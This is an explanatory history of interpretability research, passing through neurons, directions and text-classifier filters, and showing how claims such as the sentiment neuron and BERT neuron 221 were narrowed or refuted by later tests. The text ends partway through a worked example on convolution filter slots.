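# Explanations of neural network components that later evidence overturned: a history

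## How networks are explained part by part

A neural network is a computer program that uses a long series of simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Engineers decide how the steps connect, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside them, called *weights*, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A finished network may have billions of weights, and it comes with no description of what any one step is for or how the network reaches its answers.

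Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks work. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the modern attempts back almost to the first practical successes of deep learning in the early 2010s. One common approach is to identify what each part of a network does. Researchers have said that a filter in a text classifier detects a particular phrase, that a single neuron detects a concept, and that attention weights, which set how far a model draws on each word of its input, show why it gave its answer. Many of these explanations convinced people for years before closer tests contradicted them.

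A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher can single out for study. A *component explanation* is a claim that a component does a particular job.

### Neurons, layers and directions

The smallest component is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a fixed number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1:

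activation = max(0, 2 × first input − second input − 1)

Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is the neuron's *activation* for that input. This neuron is active when its first input is large compared with its second. If the two inputs were the brightness of neighbouring pixels, someone might reasonably call the neuron an edge detector, which would be a component explanation.

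A *layer* is a set of neurons that operate in parallel. Its activation is a list of numbers, one per neuron, which the next layer takes as input. A *direction* is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, treated as a single quantity. If two neurons have activations of 4 and 3, and a direction gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the value along that direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. A researcher can also change this value by changing the activations. Adding 3 to the first neuron's activation and 4 to the second's makes both 7 and raises the value to 9.8.

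Directions matter because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They call such neurons *polysemantic* and propose directions as the more general unit of meaning. That proposal is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list evidence for it and a fair number of counterexamples.

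Larger components do the same kind of arithmetic. A *filter* applies one small set of weights at every position in an image or a text. An *attention head* is a component of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that a head calculates how much weight to give each earlier position in the text, gathers information from those positions, and adds the result to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later parts of the model take as input. A *circuit* is a small set of connected components that a researcher has proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour.

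### Four claims that sound alike

When a researcher calls a component "the X detector", the phrase can mean any of four things:

- **The component responds to X.** Its activation tends to be higher when X is in the input.
- **An observer can read X from the component.** Somebody who had only the activation could work out whether X was there.
- **Changing the component changes the output.** If a researcher alters the activation, the network's answer about X shifts.
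- **The component is how the model does the task.** On ordinary inputs, the network gets its answer about X by way of this component, through the operation that the explanation names.

Most readers take "detector" in the last sense. The evidence usually supports one of the weaker ones.

An invented network shows how far apart they can be. It sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and two of its components, A and B, both output 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. The network combines them like this:

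score = B + max(0, A − 2)

A score above 0.5 means "favourable". Component A has no part in how this network judges reviews, and setting it to zero would not change any label. On real reviews A never rises above 1, so the second term is always zero and B determines every label. Setting B to zero would make every review unfavourable. A still responds to praise, and its value alone is enough to sort the reviews without a mistake. Forcing A up to 5 on an unfavourable review also raises the score from 0 to 3 and flips the label.

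*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions for a real behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests by chat models. If refusals correlate with a layer's activations, refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. Editing the activations to make the model refuse shows that the edit works under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will withstand new ways of getting round it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes knowing that a component matters from knowing what role it plays.

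An explanation is *identifiable* when the available evidence singles it out from all its rivals. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the film-review network, forcing either A or B upward flips the label, so that experiment does not distinguish between them, but removing each in turn does.

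### The kinds of evidence

The simplest method is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate a component most. This is quick and often suggests a name for the component. But it ignores what the component does at moderate activations, and the result depends heavily on which inputs the researcher used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried it on neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. When the inputs came from Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. When they came from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. The top sentences from a collection of novels suggested a third pattern.

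To test for *correlation*, the researcher measures how closely the activation rises and falls with X across the whole range of inputs. This method cannot separate X from whatever usually occurs with it. If favourable reviews tend to be longer, a component that tracks length will correlate with praise.

In *probing*, a researcher trains a small classifier, the *probe*, to predict X from the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about X, but not that the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions that held the objects, but altering the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, altering the activations at those positions could change the answer, although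 probes recovered little about the count from them. Hu and colleagues cite work that found the same gap in human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

*Ablation* means removing a component, or replacing its output with zero, an average or some other stand-in, to see how the network's performance changes. A drop in performance shows that the component matters, but not what it contributes. A component may still matter even if performance holds up because, as Hu and colleagues note, later parts of a transformer can partly compensate for a missing attention head. They compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing properly when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region but recover when the damage is permanent.

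*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" rather than "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are. Patching a whole component uses only values that the component actually takes, so it avoids the problem in the film-review network. Copying A from a favourable review would set it to 1 and change nothing.

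Patching a *direction* can bring the trap back. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden layer holds (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

In normal runs, only the third unit contributes to the output. The first has no effect on it, and the second is zero in every normal run. Patching the direction that combines the first two units equally, from a run on input 3 into a run on input 1, raises the sum of those units from 1 to 3. The hidden layer for input 1 is (1, 0, 1), and the patch splits the increase evenly between the two units, giving (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the network had received a 3. So X is readable along this direction and patching it has the predicted effect, but only through a unit that is zero in every normal run.

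Makelov and colleagues concede that in a network this small the labels depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the hidden layer can turn the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. They also found the effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Patching one direction inside a layer of neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average, while patching the entire layer slightly increased it.

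A *random baseline* repeats the analysis where no relevant mechanism exists, for instance on an untrained network, on shuffled labels or on a direction picked by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with BERT. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons they examined and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. The patterns were real, but they gave no reason to think that neurons were special. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), on models' explanations of themselves, reports three results that each looked persuasive alone but failed the control designed for it: a few components that recovered most of an effect, a patch that visibly changed an explanation, and a direction that predicted a variable almost perfectly.

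An explanation can pass several standard tests and still fail another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads that a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5, against at most 1.6 for other kinds of prompt. Probes could read the type of task from the heads, and restoring the leading head's original activation across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. If that head carried the instruction "add", moving its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. This did raise the probability of the original addition prompt's answer by a factor of about 3.4. But in the control, where both prompts asked for the same computation, the probability of the source prompt's answer rose by a factor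 of 3.8. The patch had moved general context from one prompt to the other, not the operation of adding. Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and does not rule out that some other component holds such an instruction.

A strong case that a component is how the model does the task needs several tests that could fail in different ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four results that should appear together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Olah and colleagues came close to that standard for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, with seven lines of evidence. In one, they used artificial images of curves at many angles. In another, they wrote a set of weights by hand, based on their own explanation of the neurons, and these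 weights largely reproduced the original neurons' behaviour.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output can be *plausible* (convincing to people) without being *faithful* (accurate about how the model reached that output). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, building on earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

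They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

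Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it is wrong. They ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

### Four verdicts

For the same reason, "true" and "false" are too blunt for the history of component explanations. Four verdicts fit the cases better:

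- **Refuted:** the claim failed a test that it had to pass, or its evidence turned out to be no better than a random baseline. Strictly, a failed baseline defeats the argument for a claim and not the claim itself, which might still be true by luck.
- **Narrowed:** the claim holds for fewer inputs or models than its authors first said, or only in a weaker sense, as when "this is how the model does it" shrinks to "this responds to X".
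- **Replaced by a better account:** a rival explanation covers the original findings and also later results that the first explanation could not accommodate.
- **Still disputed:** researchers who know the experiments disagree about what they establish, or nobody has yet run the test that would decide.

*Overturned* covers claims that have been refuted, narrowed or replaced, because in each case a well-informed researcher can no longer assert the claim as originally stated. The word applies to the explanation, not to the measurements behind it, which are often still correct. Component A, for example, does output 1 for every favourable review. A disputed claim does not count as overturned, since it may still prove correct.

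## Single neurons as detectors of concepts, 2012–2021

Neuroscientists have long asked whether the brain contains cells that each respond to one kind of thing. Such a cell is informally called a *grandmother cell*, after the extreme case of a neuron that responds only to the sight of your grandmother. Researchers have recorded neurons in the temporal cortex that respond mainly to faces or hands, and perhaps some that respond to one particular person. In the early 2010s, researchers at Google and Stanford looked for such neurons in an artificial network trained without labels identifying faces.

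### The face neuron and the cat neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a nine-layer network with a billion adjustable connections on still frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned without labels by encoding each frame and then reconstructing it, with a penalty that kept most of the code close to zero. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. They presented the work at a conference in 2012.

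To look for a face detector, the researchers ran 37,000 test images through the network, 13,026 of them showing faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 cut-off values and kept the one that best separated faces from other pictures. The best neuron sorted 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, so the neuron made about half as many errors. In similar tests, the best neurons for cat faces and human bodies scored about 75% and 77%.

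Choosing the best of many neurons and the best of 20 cut-offs inflates the score. But the same selection applied to the untrained network gave a best neuron that scored only 67.0% on faces. The best of 100,000 simple templates, cut from the training images, scored 74%. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the frames in which a standard program had found a face, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5%, so the network did learn something from seeing faces. However, the face pictures came from one collection and all the others from another, so differences in framing or style could account for part of the score.

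Le and colleagues also looked at the 48 test images that activated the neuron most, and computed an artificial image to activate it as strongly as possible. The test images and the artificial image all showed faces, so Le and colleagues concluded that the neuron had learned the concept of a face. Their evidence supports the two weakest senses of "detector": the neuron responds to faces, and an observer can use its activation to tell whether a face is present, with an error rate of nearly one in five. They did not alter the neuron to see what would change. The strongest sense hardly applies, since the network's task was to reconstruct images, not to recognise faces.

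### Random directions and rotated axes

Two years later came a challenge to the whole practice of naming neurons. The usual method was to collect the images that activate a neuron most. If φ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in a layer, and e is a list with a 1 in the neuron's place and 0 everywhere else, this means finding the images with the highest value of

φ(x) · e

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of many neurons' activations. In a network that read handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron were digits with a round lower stroke. The top images for random directions had equally obvious features in common, such as a loop at the lower left. The same was true of AlexNet,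 a well-known photograph classifier. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that the images that most activated a random combination of neurons shared a theme as clearly as the images that most activated a single neuron. If that was right, a shared theme was no evidence that a neuron had a special role. But the paper relied on judging the images by eye and reported no count of how often neurons and random combinations produced a clear theme.

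Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a score. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appeared: lamps, wheels, stripes, colours and so on. In these image networks, a "neuron" (or "unit") means one filter together with its outputs at every position in the picture, so its activation forms a coarse map. Bau and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the picture and kept only the regions where the activation was in the neuron's top 0.5% across the whole collection. Then they compared those regions with the marked ones:

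score = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

This ratio is called *intersection over union*. Suppose a neuron highlights 100 pixels, lamps fill 120, and 20 pixels are in both. The score is 20 ÷ 200 = 0.10. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, so this one would qualify as a lamp detector, although 80% of the pixels it highlights are not part of a lamp. They found that a different threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

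Human raters also checked the automatic labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that recognised scenes, raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those neurons, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group accepted 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had too few words for simple colours and textures.

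Bau and colleagues used the score to test the 2013 claim. They rotated the axes of that last convolutional layer, which means replacing its 256 neurons with 256 mixtures of them at right angles to one another. With only two neurons, one for lamps and one for wheels, a rotation by 45 degrees would give one mixture that rises with both and another that rises with wheels and falls with lamps. A later layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can classify just as well as before. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if concepts lay in every direction equally. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls, and a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in a second network too.

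This result narrows the claim of Szegedy and colleagues but is consistent with their observations. A random direction can have a coherent set of top images and still match no labelled concept across a large collection, because the overlap score also falls when the direction misses instances of the concept. In these vision networks, individual neurons match nameable concepts far more often than random directions do. The rotation experiment does not test whether the network relies on those neurons.

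### Whether selective neurons matter

The obvious test is to remove the neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, first measured how strongly each neuron favours one class of image over the others:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over all other classes) ÷ (their sum)

A neuron whose activation averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. A selectivity of 1 means the neuron is active for only one class, and 0 means its average activation is the same for every class. Morcos and colleagues then fixed each neuron's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

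Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing more selective neurons did more damage to a network's performance. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Selectivity did not predict damage in a large ImageNet classifier either. Morcos and colleagues warned that analysing highly selective neurons could mislead people about how networks work. They also noted that their selectivity index gives a low score to a neuron that carries a little information about every class. The results were similar when they used mutual information, which credits such neurons.

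Within months, members of the Network Dissection team replied with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, then measured the effect on each class separately. One neuron in an AlexNet trained to classify 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it could not be seen in the overall figure.

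Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst result among 365 classes exaggerates these drops, since some class will always do badly by chance. The examples shown are more persuasive, because the damaged classes matched what the neuron responded to. Removing the ten most important neurons for a class cut its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random neurons made a negligible difference. A neuron's selectivity was also a good predictor of how much its removal damaged the worst-hit class.

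The 2018 measurements agree, but researchers disagree about what to infer from them. Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that removing one neuron at a time can mislead, because other neurons may carry the same information, and that it cannot show whether a network needed selective neurons in the first place. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), that networks do not need to learn selective neurons and that learning them sometimes hurts performance. This undermines the idea that selective neurons are essential to image recognition in general, but it does not settle what the bed neuron does in a network that has one. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) still defends studying single neurons as a way to find out which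 visual concepts a classifier uses for which scenes.

### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), from OpenAI, described the best-known single neuron in a language model. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, usually a single character. The network had a layer of 4,096 neurons whose activations were updated after each byte, and its training used no labels for whether a review was favourable. They then trained a simple classifier to judge reviews from the neurons' final activations, and found that one neuron had a very large influence on its judgments.

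A cut-off on the sentiment neuron alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to mean that this neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. They also fixed the neuron's value while the model generated reviews. The reviews were favourable when the value was 1 and negative when it was −1, though the negative ones sometimes contained a kind sentence. This was stronger evidence than Le and colleagues had for the face neuron, because it included an intervention.

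The inference from the small gap was the weak point. If many neurons carry the same information, one of them can do nearly as well as all of them without being the only place where the information is stored. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by deleting the neuron from the classifier's inputs and training the classifier again. These are their accuracies on four sets of reviews, in per cent:

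| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by less than one point on three datasets and raised it slightly on the fourth. On the Stanford dataset, Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of these classifiers outperformed the sentiment neuron. These results refute the claim that nearly all the sentiment information sits in one neuron.

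Other claims about the neuron hold up better than some retellings suggest. It is unusually informative, since it took about 100 other neurons to match it. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it from the inputs of a separate classifier, not from the language model, so their result does not show how much the language model relied on it when writing reviews, and does not contradict the finding that changing the neuron changes the reviews. They also trained a similar model and again found one strongly predictive neuron, but with the signs reversed.

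They also found that the activations at the end of a review depend heavily on its last few words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Stanford set cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used each neuron's average activation over the whole text still scored 89.13%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten cut accuracy to about 50%.

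Later language models do seem to represent sentiment compactly, though not necessarily in a neuron. According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a single direction captures most of the sentiment representation across a range of models and tasks, and intervening on that direction affects the output.

### One BERT neuron, four collections of text

By 2021 researchers were looking for concept neurons in much larger language models, often by the old method of reading the examples that activated a neuron most. The BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues shows most clearly how that method goes wrong. They fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. For each sentence they recorded the 768 numbers that the last layer outputs at a marker position, which researchers commonly use as a summary of the sentence.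 Then they picked a neuron, sorted each collection by that neuron's activation, and gave annotators the top ten sentences from each.

Neuron 221 seemed to respond to song questions on Quora and dated events on Wikipedia, but the sentences from the novels that activated it most described people taking something, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one collection would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it. Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

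The way BERT arranges sentences explains this. Each list of 768 numbers is a point in a space, and sentences with similar content tend to have nearby points. The top ten sentences for a neuron are the ten points that lie farthest in one direction. Similarly, the ten northernmost buildings in a city would probably stand in the same few streets and look alike. They might be Victorian terraces in one city and tower blocks in another, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the first city that "north" means Victorian terraces. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four collections, like different cities, occupy largely separate regions of the space, and that a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from.

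This also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues found random directions so easy to interpret. The images or sentences that lie farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other.

Two other factors contributed to the illusion. Some sentences are extreme in many directions at once. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns, from about 0.5 patterns per list to more than 1.5.

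Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meanings that held across collections. They split the sentences into five bands, from low activation to high, and checked whether words became steadily more or less common as activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a consistent trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. But a pattern found in one collection usually doesn't hold in the others.

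A top-ten list is also a tiny sample, about one sentence in 16,000 for the 164,246 sentences from Quora. It leaves out any input that fits the proposed name but does not activate the neuron. A wrong name can therefore fit every top-ten list drawn from the same source.

### Polysemantic neurons and curve detectors

A neuron may have no single meaning even when its whole scale is considered. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported neurons in the later layers of an image classifier that seemed to respond to a mixture of things. Images computed to activate one of them repeatedly showed a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Olah and colleagues made such polysemantic neurons a central problem. They checked whether their neuron for cats and cars responded to something the two share, perhaps a rounded shiny shape. The images they computed for it instead showed separate things,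 including the cat's eyes and whiskers.

Neurons with several meanings make it much harder to trace how a network works. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks mix features in this way because it lets them represent more features than they have neurons, a hypothesis they called superposition.

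Some researchers continued to explain networks through single neurons, and their main evidence was a family of ten curve detectors in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) broke down what "detector" means into four claims and tested each. They claimed that these neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies curves, that they do so regardless of colour or texture, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

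Top examples alone could have misled the team here too, because many of the images that most activated neuron 379 were clocks. So one team member took more than 800 images from every level of activation and labelled them by hand without seeing the activations. High activations went with clear curves in the right orientation, moderate ones with flawed curves, and strongly negative values (before the ReLU set them to zero) with curves facing the wrong way. To check that the neuron wasn't detecting clocks, the team traced which neurons in the previous layer had caused each activation, and found that they were the ones that responded to parts of the curve.

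Next the team drew its own curves. The best drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Sharp angles activated it less, but the effect grew as the team rounded the corners. When the team rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron gradually became inactive as the next in the family became active. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-written curve detectors matched the learned ones across a range of sizes and orientations.

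A false explanation would have had trouble passing all of these tests, because the tests could fail for different reasons. The team reported that curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of neuron 379's total activation, weighted by how often each activation level occurs. It attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible but not proven. The team also reported that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and that the family covers some orientations poorly.

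The tests used independent methods, but the same small group designed and ran them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeats the test with drawn curves and compares the neurons with curve-detecting directions found by a later method, the sparse autoencoder. That project first had to correct small differences in a popular copy of InceptionV1 that significantly altered the copy's behaviour, so an explanation of a neuron applies to one exact network. Olah and colleagues did see curve detectors in several other image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG19, but called that evidence anecdotal.

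No evidence has yet overturned the original claim about curves. It is more modest than the early claims about faces and sentiment, because it concerns a simple shape, a few layers from the input, in a network whose weights people can follow by hand. None of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues list measures how much InceptionV1's final labels depend on these neurons.

### Checking neuron explanations today

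Few neurons will get months of study by a team of experts, so researchers now generate explanations automatically and use a score to pick out the good ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested these scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In one simple example, a neuron that detects pets is active for pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a researcher checks only whether the pictures that activate the neuron fit the explanation, "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. Checking only whether the neuron is active for every picture that fits the explanation gives full marks to "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union, the score used in Network Dissection, gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog", 0.5 to "animal" and 0.33 to "cat".

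Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for methods that score explanations of neurons. One randomly deletes half of the labels for the correct concept, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds false labels, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 methods they tried on vision and language models, only five passed, including intersection over union and ordinary correlation. Checking only the examples that activate a neuron most failed, although they call this perhaps the most common way to evaluate such explanations. Bau and colleagues had used an overlap score, which passes, and in the same paper a survey of human raters who saw only the most activating regions, which is close to the method that failed.

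Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as a minimum requirement. Even with a scoring method that passes both, a wrong explanation can still score well if the inputs are too narrow, for example if all the inputs for neuron 221 came from Quora. These scores also measure only how well an explanation predicts when a neuron is active, so an explanation of a neuron that the network ignores could get a perfect score.

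## Convolution filters as phrase detectors in text, 2014–2018

From 2014, researchers named the filters in text classifiers, much as others had named neurons in image networks. These filters are easier to check than neuron 221 in BERT because each one covers only a few neighbouring words at a time, its score is a simple sum, and in the most common design its highest score goes directly into the classifier's decision.

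### Kim's text network

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described the design that later work treats as standard. The network first replaces each word with a *word vector*, a list of 300 numbers taken from an earlier model trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, but so do some opposites, such as "good" and "bad".

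A filter then slides along the text and scores every *n-gram*, or run of n neighbouring words. For a filter h words wide, the score at position i is

c(i) = f(w · x(i) + b)

Here x(i) is the vectors of the h words from position i onwards, joined into one long list. As in a single neuron, w is the weights, b is the bias, and f is a function such as the ReLU. A filter three words wide has 3 × 300 = 900 weights. In a text of N words it produces N − h + 1 scores, and *max-pooling* keeps only the highest:

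pooled value = max(c(1), c(2), …, c(N − h + 1))

Kim used 100 filters at each of three widths (three, four and five words), so the network turns a text of any length into 300 pooled values. For each class, a linear classifier multiplies these values by a set of weights and adds up the results. The network predicts the class with the highest total. This simple network beat the best earlier results on four of seven benchmarks.

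Each pooled value comes from a single n-gram, so a researcher can trace any decision back to the phrases that pooling selected. This made it natural to think of the filters as phrase detectors.

### The accepted account

Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom wrote in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014), published a few months before Kim's paper, that a filter learns to recognise "a specific class of n-grams". Their network was similar to Kim's but used more elaborate pooling. For each of 288 detectors, they ranked all the seven-word sequences in their validation and test data. They printed the top five for four detectors, which they labelled "positive", "negative", "not" and "too". One sequence, ", too dull and pretentious to be" (the comma counts as a word), is in the top five for both "negative" and "too". It fits both labels, so it gives no reason to prefer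 one over the other.

Goldberg's *A Primer on Neural Networks for NLP* (2016) gave the account that became common wisdom. "Ideally", each filter would "specialize" in one sort of predictor, and max-pooling would pick out the most important predictor of each sort. The title of Goldberg's 2017 textbook chapter on the same networks, *Ngram Detectors*, had no such hedge.

Part of this account is true by design, because a filter three words wide can respond only to three-word runs, and max-pooling passes on only the filter's highest score. The account also claimed that each filter specialises in one family of n-grams and that the highest-scoring n-grams are the ones that matter, and these claims needed evidence.

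### Phrases that win by accident

Goldberg then helped test both claims in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018). They trained networks of Kim's type to label reviews as positive or negative, using three datasets: about 10,000 short film reviews, 225,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses.

Max-pooling selects an n-gram for every filter, even when nothing in the text fits the filter. In one favourable review of a product that "fits perfectly", six of a small network's ten filters counted towards "negative". One of these selected "looking and offers", with a score of only 1.22, while a filter that counted towards "positive" gave ". very well" a score of 5.78. Jacovi and colleagues call a selected n-gram *deliberate* if the filter scores it highly, and *accidental* if it was selected only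 because everything else scored lower.

To separate the two, they looked for a threshold for each filter. They first noted which class the filter's pooled value supports most. Then, for a possible threshold t, they calculated

purity = texts with a pooled value of at least t that the network assigns to the filter's class ÷ all texts with a pooled value of at least t

Suppose a "positive" filter has a pooled value of 3 or more on 200 reviews, and the network labels 150 of them positive. The purity at 3 is then 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75. Jacovi and colleagues set each filter's threshold at the lowest value that reached a purity of 0.75, and replaced every pooled value below it with zero. This removed about 44% of the pooled values in the film-review network, yet performance improved slightly. Removing 99.99% of one filter's values did not harm the network.

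An explanation that lists every winning phrase will therefore include many that the network does not need. The 44% figure is less certain than that conclusion. Jacovi and colleagues chose 0.75 because it worked well in their experiments, and they report no comparison with removing the same number of values at random. They also removed each filter's lowest values, some of which would have had little effect on the totals.

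### Two families in one filter

An n-gram's score is a sum, so it can be split into one score per word. Jacovi and colleagues call each word's position in the filter a *slot*. For one filter in the electronics network, the highest-scoring phrase in real text was "poorly designed junk":

5.47 + 0.97 + 0.87 = 7.31

Choosing the best word for each slot separately gives "poorly displaying landfill", which scores much higher:

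5.47 + 3.06 + 1.75 = 10.28

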